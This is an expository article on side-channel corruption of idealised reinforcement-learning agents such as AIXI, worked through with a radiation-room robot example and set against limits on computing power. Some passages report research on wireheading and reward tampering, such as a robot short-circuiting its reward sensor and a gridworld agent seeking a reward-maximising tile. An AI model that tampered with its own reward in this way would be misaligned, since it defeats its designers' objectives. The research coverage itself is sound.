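# Side-channel corruption of an agent's own reasoning, and robustness to it, in idealised reinforcement-learning agents

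## Agents, environments and the line between them

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act from rewards. The agent takes an action, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward over time. Most researchers in the field build agents that run on real machines. A smaller group works on universal artificial intelligence, a theory of what the best possible agent would do with unlimited computing power. The theory centres on AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

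The definition of AIXI leaves out the hardware, so nothing in the modelled world can affect the process that picks the actions. In a real agent, heat can make a processor err, radiation can flip a bit in memory, and a person with access can edit the code. Side-channel corruption is a change to an agent's choices, memory or code that arrives by a route missing from the agent's model of the world. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, criticised AIXI for this gap, and Cole Wyeth, Hutter and others have since proposed agents that account for such corruption. Both the criticism and the proposals depend on exactly what the original definitions include.

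### The interaction loop

At each time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…

A policy and an environment together generate a history. The policy, π, gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. The environment, ν, gives the probability of each possible percept for every history and the action that follows it, written ν(eₜ | history, aₜ). The environment may draw on the entire past, and its behaviour may change over time. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this covers the standard textbook setting, the Markov decision process, as a special case in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action.

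The two rules are not symmetrical. An environment takes actions as input and returns probabilities for percepts alone. Leike and Hutter (2015) stress in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. It therefore cannot give the probability that the agent will, for example, turn left.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual device is a discount factor γ, somewhere between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of policy π in environment ν is

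V = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has value 1, a single reward of 1 now has value 0.1, and the same reward one step later has value 0.09. Some papers instead add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed lifetime. Either way, the action value, Q, is the value of taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards.

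### AIXI

An agent that knew the true environment could calculate the best action. AIXI doesn't know it, so it uses a weighted mixture of all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate with the help of random numbers. Each environment's starting weight is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments start with much more weight than complicated ones. After each percept, AIXI applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that environment had assigned to the percept, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

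Suppose the agent considers only two environments, with shortest programs of 10 and 12 bits. The first starts with four times the weight of the second. The agent then receives a percept that had probability 0.1 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability changes the odds from 4:1 to 0.4:0.8, so the first environment now has weight 1/3 and the second 2/3.

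The mixture, written ξ, is itself a rule that gives probabilities of percepts for any history and action. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments under the starting weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. They also note that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action's value in ξ already includes the expected reward from using what the agent learns.

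For an agent with a lifetime of two steps, the first action is the a₁ that attains the maximum in

max over a₁, sum over e₁, max over a₂, sum over e₂ of (r₁ + r₂) × ξ(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂)

The double bar marks the actions as input. Longer lifetimes add more alternations, and the discounted case is the limit as the number of alternations goes to infinity.

A robot with two steps left, and no discounting, shows how the formula works. It can return to its dock, for a total reward of 0.6, or it can drive to a tank and read the gauge. Driving earns nothing in itself. The two environments from above, now at weights 1/3 and 2/3, give the reading "full" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, so the mixture gives it 1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.6. At the tank the robot either drains it or leaves it alone, and the two environments agree about the rewards:

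| Gauge reading | Probability in the mixture | Reward for draining | Reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Empty | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The calculation works backwards from the end. After "full", the better action is to drain, worth 1. After "empty", it is to leave, worth 0.5. The average over readings is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is higher than 0.6, so the robot drives to the tank. This procedure, which takes the maximum at the robot's moves and the average at the world's, is usually called expectimax.

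The calculation does not use the probability that the robot will drain the tank after reading "full". It takes the larger of the two numbers and carries it back up the tree. As Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, AIXI "does not predict its own decisions, it plans them." AIXI also does not treat its past actions as evidence. It learns from the percepts that follow them, because Bayes' rule updates the weights according to the probabilities of percepts. No environment in the mixture assigns a probability to an action, so the fact that an action occurred leaves the weights unchanged.

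### Histories the agent would not have produced

A history in which the robot returns to its dock is off-policy, because it contains an action that the robot's policy would not have chosen. Histories that the policy can produce are called on-policy. Maximising value from the start determines the agent's actions only in on-policy histories. An off-policy history has probability zero as long as the agent follows its policy, so what the agent would do there does not affect expected reward and could be anything. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, concede in a footnote that their formula for the optimal action may technically not hold off-policy.

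The common convention, which Leike and Hutter use, closes this gap by calling a policy optimal only if it attains the highest possible value after every history, including those it would never bring about. Under this definition, an optimal robot that somehow finds itself at the dock acts as well as it can from there, and treats the trip to the dock as an ordinary part of its past.

Another way to fill in the missing behaviour is for the agent to recompute its past actions instead of reading them from a record. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, mentions in passing that a deterministic policy makes this possible. The policy fixes the first action, that action and the first percept fix the second action, and so on up to the present. The recorded and recomputed actions are the same on-policy but differ off-policy, and the maximisation that defines AIXI does not specify which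 to use. This doesn't matter for an agent whose chosen actions always take effect, since it never meets an off-policy history, but it determines how an agent on unreliable hardware interprets its own past mistakes.

### Two ways to plan

Expectimax is a form of sequential planning, which evaluates the present action on the assumption that all later actions will also be chosen as planned. The alternative is one-step planning, in which the agent maximises over the present action only and predicts its later actions as it would predict anything else.

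*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI built on the second principle. Self-AIXI keeps a mixture over policies as well as one over environments, and updates the policy mixture on its own actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest Q, where Q assumes that the predicted policy will make all the later choices. Successful game-playing systems such as MuZero train a network to predict the results of their own search. Catt and colleagues wanted a theoretical account of why that should work, and corruption had little to do with their motive.

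Despite the name, the "one-step" agent takes into account rewards beyond the next one. Meulemans and colleagues, who define a similar planner, point out that it counts distant rewards just as a sequential planner does, and differs only in what it assumes about the actions that lead to them. They also define planners in between, which maximise over the next k actions and predict the rest.

The two methods can disagree in the tank example. Suppose the robot predicts that, whichever reading it gets, it will take the better action with probability 0.9. Then "full" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, "empty" is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the trip is worth about 0.73, so the robot still goes. If it predicts the better action with probability only 0.5, the trip is worth 0.46 and the robot goes to the dock instead. The break-even probability is about 0.71. A sequential planner drives to the tank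 in all these cases because it doesn't use such predictions in its calculation.

Which robot is making a mistake depends on whether the robots will control their own later actions. If they will, the doubtful one-step planner settles for 0.6 when it could have had 0.8. If something scrambles half of their actions at the tank, the sequential planner gets an expected 0.46 when it could have had 0.6, even though its plan was optimal by its own calculation. Neither way of planning is better in general, and much of the theory of corruption is an attempt to get the advantages of one without the disadvantages of the other.

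### Inside and outside the game

A dualistic agent is modelled as outside its environment, interacting with it only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and compare it to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. Similarly, AIXI adapts its actions to what it perceives, but its policy is fixed and no event in the environment can overwrite it.

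Hutter drew the same line in mechanical terms in 2003. He modelled the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share one tape for actions and another for percepts. Each also has its own work tape, and the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". To corrupt the agent's reasoning, the environment would have to write on the agent's work tape, which the set-up rules out.

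Treating an agent as separate from its environment is a good model for some purposes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this assumption accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game, and they think this explains why it is so common in AI research. No legal move lets a chess opponent edit the program's search. The assumption fails for a robot in a building, because its processor is in the same room as the objects the robot handles.

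Such a robot is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment it acts in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from MIRI, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels, so choosing well means finding the best input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, so it is not obvious what it means to compare the action she takes with those she doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an agent in Emmy's position: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings. They warn that the four are entangled, but the first and last bear most directly on corruption, because the environment can affect an agent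 made of ordinary parts, with no sealed channel around it, in many ways.

Meulemans and colleagues formalise embeddedness by replacing the separate rules for agent and environment with a single "universe" that assigns probabilities to both actions and percepts. The agent can then be uncertain about its own actions and learn from them. AIXI cannot do this simply by adding itself to its hypotheses. As Genewein and colleagues explain, every environment among those hypotheses is computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. Some later constructions avoid this problem by using reflective oracles, which answer questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

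An embedded model has to allow for the environment changing the agent. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2015 that, because the environment contains the agent, it might modify the agent's algorithm, and the agent might not take the actions it planned. They focused on other planning problems and did not pursue this one.

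## What side-channel corruption is

A side channel is any route of influence between an agent and its environment other than the modelled actions and percepts. The term comes from computer security, where it usually has a narrower meaning. *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes such attacks as relying on information leaked from a physical cryptosystem through its timing, power consumption, or electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. For example, a mathematically sound cipher can reveal its key if the chip takes slightly longer to process a 1 than a 0.

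Side channels can also carry influence into a computation. MITRE's *Side-Channel Attack*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, covers both passive channels, through which an attacker observes a computation, and active ones, through which an attacker disturbs it. An agent's heat can affect its surroundings or the agent itself. In the Heating Up game, a thought experiment by Nate Soares of MIRI, a box of prizes destroys itself if the agent gives off too much heat. Wyeth proposes a variant in which the heat stays in the agent's own hardware and makes the agent take actions it did not intend. Only Wyeth's variant involves corruption, because in Soares's game the agent's choices still take effect, although they have a consequence that the agent may not foresee.

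The agent may contribute to its own corruption, for example by computing so much that it overheats. Everitt and Hutter (2018) make the general point in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that if the environment can affect an agent other than through its observations, the agent may be able to affect itself through the environment.

Real hardware goes wrong in this way even without an attacker. When an energetic particle passes through a chip, it frees electric charge, and if enough of that charge collects in a memory cell, the stored bit flips. The chip often suffers no lasting damage, but the program now runs on a wrong value. Heat can also cause errors. Ordinary computer memory holds each bit as a small charge that leaks away, so the machine has to keep refreshing it, and in a hot chip the charge can drain before the next refresh. A hot processor may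 also switch too slowly to finish a calculation before the next clock tick, and so pass on a wrong result. Attackers cause similar faults on purpose. MITRE lists voltage and clock glitches, laser injection and targeted radiation as ways to flip bits, skip checks or bias intermediate values.

Many such faults have no effect, and others crash the program. The theory mostly deals with faults that leave the agent running but change what it does.

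### The radiation room

Wyeth reports a simple example that the mathematician Samuel Alexander suggested. A robot must clean up a nuclear disaster site, where some rooms have enough radiation to flip bits in its processor and make it misbehave. Wyeth gives no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative.

The robot starts in a corridor with no radiation and chooses between two rooms. The safe room is worth 0.7. In the hot room, the robot can "clean", for a reward of 1, or "break", for a reward of 0, but radiation there switches its choice to the other action with probability 0.4.

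A robot that enters the hot room and chooses "clean" has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so it should take the safe room. The hot room would be better only if the probability of a switch were below 0.3.

Even if AIXI knows the rewards, it plans as though its later choice will take effect, so it values the hot room at 1 and goes in. It loses 0.1 per visit on average. Wyeth argues that AIXI would never learn from these accidents and would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly. Whether that is right depends on exactly what the robot writes into its history.

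### Before and after the record

The intended action is the one the agent's policy selects, and the executed action is the one that takes place after any corruption. In the usual formalism, the history contains only one action per step, so when the two differ, it must omit one of them.

In the first case, the radiation disturbs the motor in the robot's arm but not the processor. The robot selects "clean" and records "clean", and then the arm jerks and breaks something. The history now contains the same action followed by different rewards, which is ordinary noise. The environments AIXI considers include one in which "clean" succeeds 60% of the time, and Bayes' rule moves weight towards it.

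Now suppose the radiation strikes the processor after the robot has selected "clean" but before it has recorded anything. The robot records "break", breaks something and receives a reward of 0. Every entry in this history is true. "Clean" is followed by a reward of 1 whenever it occurs and "break" by a reward of 0, and AIXI becomes more and more confident of both facts. It still estimates that its plan to enter and then clean is worth 1.

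| Where the radiation strikes | Entries from ten typical visits | Value AIXI learns for the hot room | Room AIXI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm, after the record | "clean" ten times, with reward 1 six times and 0 four times | About 0.6 | Safe |
| The processor, before the record | "clean" six times, always with reward 1, and "break" four times, always with reward 0 | About 1 | Hot |

The second history contains evidence of the fault, because an optimal robot would not have chosen "break" four times out of ten. AIXI can't use that evidence, even after more visits, because none of its hypotheses assigns probabilities to actions.

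Whether a disturbance counts as corruption therefore depends on whether it occurs before or after the action enters the history. Its physical cause, such as radiation, heat or a person tampering with the hardware, doesn't matter.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, arrive at the same test for simpler agents, in problems with a finite number of states. One of their examples is a small grid containing a bottle of whisky. Moving onto the bottle earns a small reward, but afterwards each of the agent's actions has a high chance of being random. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, drinks the whisky if its data contain the executed actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that it would learn to avoid the whisky if its data instead contained the unmodified actions, because the randomness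 would then be part of how the world responds to them.

A designer can use this to turn some corruption into ordinary noise by recording the action as early as possible. But a fault in the planning calculation occurs before there is a selected action to record. If a flipped bit makes the robot calculate that "break" is worth 2, it will select and record "break", and even a perfect log will not show the error. It is therefore better to define the intended action as the one that the policy, as a mathematical rule, gives for the history, even if the hardware never computed it.

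Recording also fails if the disturbance depends on more than the selected action. In another of Langlois and Everitt's examples, a supervisor tests a copy of the agent's policy in a simulation and, if the copy exploits a flaw in the reward function, replaces the real agent's next action with "abort". A record of the actions selected in the real task can't account for this, because the supervisor may block an action in one case and allow the same action in another, depending on what the copy did in the simulation.

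The supervisor's intervention is meant to make the agent safer. Langlois and Everitt use a single model for safety constraints, human overrides, worn actuators and physical damage, and the model does not represent whether the designer wants the interference.

### The corruption function

Wyeth makes this precise with a corruption function f. For each history h and intended action a, it gives the probability of each executed action a′, written f(a′ | h, a). The probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. In the corridor, f leaves the robot's choice alone. In the hot room it has these values:

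| Intended action | Executed: clean | Executed: break |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Break | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An outside observer sees the corrupted policy, written f∘π, which combines the agent's policy π with the corruption. To find the probability of an executed action, one adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

(f∘π)(a′ | h) = sum over a of f(a′ | h, a) × π(a | h)

If the robot's policy selects "clean" with probability p in the hot room, the robot executes "clean" with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. It therefore cleans 40% of the time if it always selects "break" and 60% of the time if it always selects "clean". Its choice of policy in the hot room can change the probability of cleaning by at most 0.2, and no policy there can earn more than 0.6.

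Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the result of the corruption the empirical policy. Their f takes the whole virtual policy as input, so they can describe the supervisor with the simulation. Apart from the policy, their f depends only on the current state, while Wyeth's can depend on the entire history.

The difference between corruption and noise also has a simple form in this notation. If the disturbance comes after the record, one can leave the policy as it is and fold f into the environment. For a single step, the probability of a percept given the recorded action becomes

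ν_f(e | h, a) = sum over a′ of f(a′ | h, a) × ν(e | h, a′)

In the hot room this gives "clean" a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. If f and ν are computable, so is ν_f, and AIXI therefore has it among its hypotheses. If the disturbance comes before the record, f is part of the policy instead, and AIXI has no hypotheses about policies. A robot that always selects "clean" in the hot room has the same chance of each reward in both cases. The two histories differ only in the action recorded with the reward, but because of that difference AIXI can learn the fault only when the disturbance comes after the record.

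### What a fault hits, how long it lasts and how much control is left

The function f describes a fault by its effect on the agent's choice. In the radiation room, the fault changes only that choice and leaves the robot's memory and program intact. Other faults change the memory or the program itself. If radiation alters the robot's memory, a working program may choose the right action for a past that never happened. For example, the robot may enter the hot room because its memory has the two rooms swapped. If radiation alters the program, the robot may misread a correct memory at every later step.

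We can still describe these deeper faults by the actions that result. But those actions depend on how the agent's policy responds to a false memory, or on what the altered program does, so a single f will not describe the same physical fault for every agent. Everitt and Hutter instead represent a change of code directly, with a function that returns the agent's next policy given its current policy, the state of the world and the latest action. The most extreme model that Wyeth and Hutter discuss, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, treats the whole agent as bits on the environment's tape.

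How long a corruption lasts matters as much as how severe it is. A flipped bit may change one action without corrupting the next, whereas the whisky affects every step that follows. Everitt and Hutter similarly distinguish a corrupted reward signal, which affects only the current step, from a corrupted reward function, which may have a lasting effect. Because f can depend on the history, it can represent both lasting and passing faults in the agent's choices. Suppose one visit to the hot room left the robot with a permanent 0.4 chance of switching its actions, and that it had five more jobs to do elsewhere, each worth 1 if done properly and 0 if not. The visit would then reduce its expected later rewards by 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is more than it could earn in the room.

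Wyeth separately defines two cases by how much control the agent keeps over its actions. He describes them as contrived and uses them to make the behaviour of one of his agents easy to analyse. In a "noisy" situation, every action other than the intended one has the same small probability δ of replacing it, and δ is less than 1 divided by the number of available actions, so the intended action is still the most likely one to occur. With two actions the limit is 1/2, so the hot room, where the probability of a switch is 0.4, is noisy. In an "out-of-control" situation, the executed action does not depend on the intended one. That would be true of the hot room if the probability of a switch were exactly 0.5, or if the radiation always made the robot break things.

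These cases leave out many kinds of fault. A fault that always swapped "clean" and "break" would be neither noisy nor out of control, because the robot's choice would still fully determine what happened. A robot that knew about the swap could choose "break" in order to clean. Faults can also be biased, for instance by turning "clean" into "break" but never "break" into "clean".

The agent's earlier choices still matter when it has no control at a later step. If the robot had no influence over what it did in the hot room, only its decision in the corridor would matter, and radiation doesn't affect that decision.

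### Corrupted rewards and deliberate tampering

Much of the literature on corruption in reinforcement learning is about rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper models this with a function from a state and its true reward to the reward the agent observes. In the shower, that function returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

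The shower robot does what it chooses to do, but its data are wrong and make the shower look better than it is. In the radiation room the data are right, because the robot receives 0 when it breaks something and 0 is the correct reward. The robot goes wrong there because it assumes that its next choice will take effect.

The two problems are also difficult for different reasons. Everitt and colleagues proved that if any true reward function and any corruption of it are possible, no agent can reliably do well. Every agent's worst-case regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Without further information, the shower robot cannot know whether to bake cakes instead, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. Part of the problem, according to Everitt and colleagues, is that the agent can learn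 a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other evidence can show that the observed reward is too high.

Action corruption does not create that obstacle. A robot with correct rewards can compare its average reward in the two rooms, 0.6 and 0.7, and stay out of the hot one. AIXI, however, has no way of putting this comparison into its plans. Both kinds of corruption can affect the same machine, and some cases are borderline. A faulty sensor that sends a wrong reward corrupts the percept, and so acts through a modelled channel. If the sensor sends the right reward and radiation later changes the stored number, the fault corrupts memory and falls under the definition used here.

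An agent might also alter its own workings on purpose to obtain more reward, a behaviour called wireheading. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) study several targets of this tampering, including the reward signal, the observations, the agent's beliefs and the code that updates those beliefs. They tested several versions in simulated gridworlds, with an approximation of AIXI as the agent. In one, stepping on a blue tile replaced every later reward with the largest whole number the software could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. When the agent planned far enough ahead, it consistently went to the tile.

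Radiation might damage some of these same targets, such as stored beliefs and update code, but the change comes about differently. Majha and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where tampering is the rational choice for the agent, given its design. The agent can reach the blue tile with ordinary actions and receives the benefit as an ordinary percept, so it can plan to go there even if it has no concept of its own hardware. The robot in the hot room exposes itself to radiation by deciding to enter, but it goes in to clean, and the switched action is not part of its plan.

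## How corruption differs from limited computing power

A robot can also do badly in the hot room because it has too little computing power. If it has to act before it has worked out which action is "clean", it may break something even when there is no radiation. AIXI never has this problem because its computing power is unlimited. The MIRI researchers who criticised AIXI objected both to the assumption that nothing can disturb the agent's hardware and to the assumption that thinking uses no resources.

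Wyeth proposes treating corruption and limited computing power separately. He writes that some problems of embeddedness "really have nothing to do with computational bounds", and his main example is an environment that corrupts an agent's source code. He therefore asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act, and leaves bounded agents to other theories. At first he hoped that AIXI could help explain bounded agents too, and imagined a version of it that would send a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning engine. He gave up because AIXI's computing power seemed too great for the exercise to be informative. An agent that can compute everything itself doesn't need a weaker engine, or even a calculator or a scratchpad.

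### Four cases

An agent's computing power can be bounded or unbounded, and its hardware can be shielded from outside influence or exposed to it. Suppose that in the hot room a bounded robot runs out of time on one visit in ten and selects "break" by mistake, while an unbounded robot always selects "clean". As before, radiation switches an exposed robot's choice with probability 0.4.

| | Shielded | Exposed |
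|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Selects "clean" every time and always executes it. Hot room worth 1 | Selects "clean" every time but executes it 60% of the time. Hot room worth 0.6 |
| Bounded | Selects "clean" 90% of the time and always executes its choice. Hot room worth 0.9 | Selects "clean" 90% of the time but executes it 58% of the time. Hot room worth 0.58 |

Corruption and limited computing power can each occur without the other. The unbounded, exposed robot reasons without error, but radiation still switches its choice. The bounded, shielded robot makes reasoning errors, but it carries out whatever action it selects. The two problems also need different remedies. For the robot with both, unlimited computing power would add only 0.02 to the value of the hot room, while a shield would add 0.32.

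More computing power does not help an exposed robot choose between the rooms either. A faster processor would only bring an approximation of AIXI closer to AIXI's estimate of 1 for the hot room, which leads to the wrong choice.

The corruption function f does not depend on how the agent selected its action, so the same f applies to a robot that looks up its actions in a table and to one that compares every computable environment.

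Demski and Garrabrant are less willing to divide the subject. They list being smaller than the environment as one of four features of an embedded agent, and give examples of how the four interact. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's inputs and outputs are. Every physical agent has limited computing power and is exposed to corruption, so the two problems occur together in practice. They are still separate problems, but a solution for the exposed robot with unlimited computing power might need more computing power than any real robot has.

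### Uncertainty about the results of computations

Much of the work on bounded agents concerns computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a computation will output. For example, a person can know what a prime number is and still not know whether a particular 40-digit number is prime. More calculation would settle the question without any new observations. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it gives logically equivalent statements the same probability. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, discovering that two statements are equivalent can take a great deal of computation.

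Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a problem with simply limiting an ideal predictor's computing power. If the predictor considers only programs that are shorter than some limit and run for at most t steps per turn, it must itself run for more than t steps per turn to compare them all. A universe that contains the predictor must run for at least as long, so that universe is not among the programs considered. The predictor therefore gives probability zero to its own existence, even if no stray particle ever hits its hardware.

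Logical induction is one attempt at a better theory. *Logical Induction* (2016), from MIRI, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the outputs of long-running computations, and often learns to predict them long before it could check them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Roughly, the prices are good enough if no fast trading strategy that risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits from them. However, *ARCHES* notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

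An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations, instead of choosing again after each one. It may therefore accept a loss in its actual situation in exchange for a gain in one that might have arisen. The usual version of UDT also has to cover uncertainty about computations, and in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025) Wyeth counts the lack of a satisfactory account of that uncertainty as a problem for the theory.

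An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probabilities, rather than putting a single probability on everything it is unsure of, and picks the action with the best worst-case expected value. Infra-Bayesianism was developed for non-realisable problems, in which the true process is not among the agent's hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that this obstacle arises in several questions, including embedded agency. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the first implementation as a reinforcement-learning agent, for simple problems in which the situation never changes. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents.

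The radiation room illustrates the worst-case rule. Suppose the robot knows only that the probability of a switch is between 0.1 and 0.4. If it always selects "clean", the hot room is worth between 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that treats every value in the range as equally likely calculates an average value of 0.75 and goes in. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst case, 0.6, with the 0.7 it would get by staying out, and stays out.

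The robot in this example is uncertain about the radiation, though, not about any computation. Even from a complete list of every program's outputs, it could not learn how often particles will hit its processor. Stating the corruption problem requires only a policy, an environment and f. Solving it may require more, partly because AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, but unlimited computing power gives an agent no advantage in comparing 0.6 with 0.7.

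### The Heating Up game

Soares's Heating Up game combines demanding computation with a side channel. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X opens the box and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to undo. The box also has a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

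Soares argues that no combination of agent and environment in Hutter's framework can represent this game. Suppose one program outputs P immediately, while another works on the hash for an hour, gives up and then outputs P. Both have the same history and take the same action, but the first receives a reward of 1 and the second receives 0. An environment in Hutter's sense takes only the history and the action as input, so it has to give both programs the same chance of each reward.

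*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) develops a decision theory that can represent such a game by letting the agent choose a program instead of an action. The payoff depends on both the program's answer and a measure of its complexity, such as its running time. In one example, the program's task is to determine whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer within 2²⁰ steps is worth 10, a correct answer that takes longer is worth 0, and a quick "pass" is worth 1. These are the same three payoffs as in the Heating Up game. The agent can also be unsure how long a program will take or whether its answer will be right. But nothing alters the chosen program's answer, so the model includes a penalty for thinking but no corruption.

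Wyeth thinks the Heating Up game is a poor example of AIXI's flaws. He argues that if an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn how those computations affect the world, including the box. If it has no such control, the game is unfair to it, although it could still predict the heating with enough experience of similar situations.

Some experimental evidence supports the first half of this argument. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), Orenstein, Chen and colleagues modified DQN, a standard agent that learned to play Atari games by choosing an action 12 times per second of play. Their version also chose how long to hold each action, and lost a small amount of reward each time it made a new decision. After training with the same number of decisions as the ordinary version, it scored higher on 75% of the games while averaging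 3.6 decisions per second. Its worst result was on *Demon Attack*, where it scored 30% lower.

These agents had 40 million decisions to learn from, whereas an agent may meet Soares's box only once. They controlled how often they made a decision, but not how much computation each decision took. The result makes Wyeth's claim plausible for an agent with plenty of relevant experience. It doesn't answer Soares's formal point, because AIXI itself, unlike its approximations, doesn't have to ration computation or run on hardware that could heat up.

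In Wyeth's variant, the heat corrupts the agent's own choices. Suppose the box has no thermometer, but working on the hash makes the processor so hot that the agent drops the box with probability 0.95, whatever it selects. Dropping the box earns nothing, so working on the hash is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the agent should take the single prize, worth 1.

Giving the agent control over its computing no longer solves the problem, even if starting a calculation is a separate action and the agent can observe its own temperature. An approximation of AIXI will soon learn that calculating makes it hot, but it can't learn how its temperature affects its choices. It will still value the calculation at 10, because it plans to select X afterwards. If the fault occurs before the action is recorded, the history seems to support this valuation, as it did in the radiation room.

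Heat can also reduce computing power, because many processors slow down when they get hot. A robot with a fixed deadline will then plan less thoroughly and may select a different action. This effect of heat counts as side-channel corruption, but a limit on computing power that the designer chose in advance does not.

### Objections to the separation

Wyeth raises the worry that a theory of unbounded embedded agents could be a "theory of nothing". If the universe has limited computing power, so does every agent inside it, and the theory describes agents that cannot exist. One answer is to treat the unbounded agent as the limit of a series of real agents with increasing computing power. But Wyeth points out that the limit may depend on how the agent's computing power grows relative to its environment's.

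A robot whose computing power grows without limit may still fail to guess the key to a lock if the number of possible keys grows faster. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A robot that can try 4ⁿ keys always opens the lock, but one that can try only 1.5ⁿ has a 0.75ⁿ chance of success, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The radiation room does not have this problem. With the switching probability fixed at 0.4, no amount of computing power makes the hot room worth more than 0.6, so the safe room is the right choice at every stage and in the limit. In the overheating variant, if the heat from each step of computation falls as fast as the number of steps grows, the processor stays at the same temperature. If it falls more slowly, more powerful agents run hotter and are therefore more corrupted. The "theory of nothing" objection is therefore strongest when the corruption depends on the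 agent's own computing.

Researchers also disagree about what a theory of bounded agents would look like. In the comments on *We are confused about agency* (2026), Wyeth sees no reason to expect a single elegant one. One commenter replied that any comprehensive theory of bounded agents should at least agree with the theory of unbounded agents in the limit. Wyeth accepted this but pointed out that it doesn't show such a theory exists. If the commenter is right, results about unbounded agents would still be useful for testing any later theory of bounded ones.

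A second objection is that a real agent may be unable to tell its own approximation errors from corruption. Suppose a robot looks for corruption by recomputing its past choices and comparing them with what it did. On Monday it has one second to plan, and it selects and executes "break". On Tuesday it gets a faster processor, reconsiders Monday's decision and arrives at "clean". Nothing interfered with the robot on Monday, but the mismatch looks the same as one caused by radiation.

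Wyeth has suggested that some approximations of hardened AIXI, the version of AIXI that recomputes its past choices, might reason this way and conclude that acquiring more computing power reduces corruption. He has not been able to prove it. The conclusion would be partly right, since more computing power does reduce mistakes. But the robot would be wrong about why, and might avoid rooms where planning is hard as if they were radioactive.

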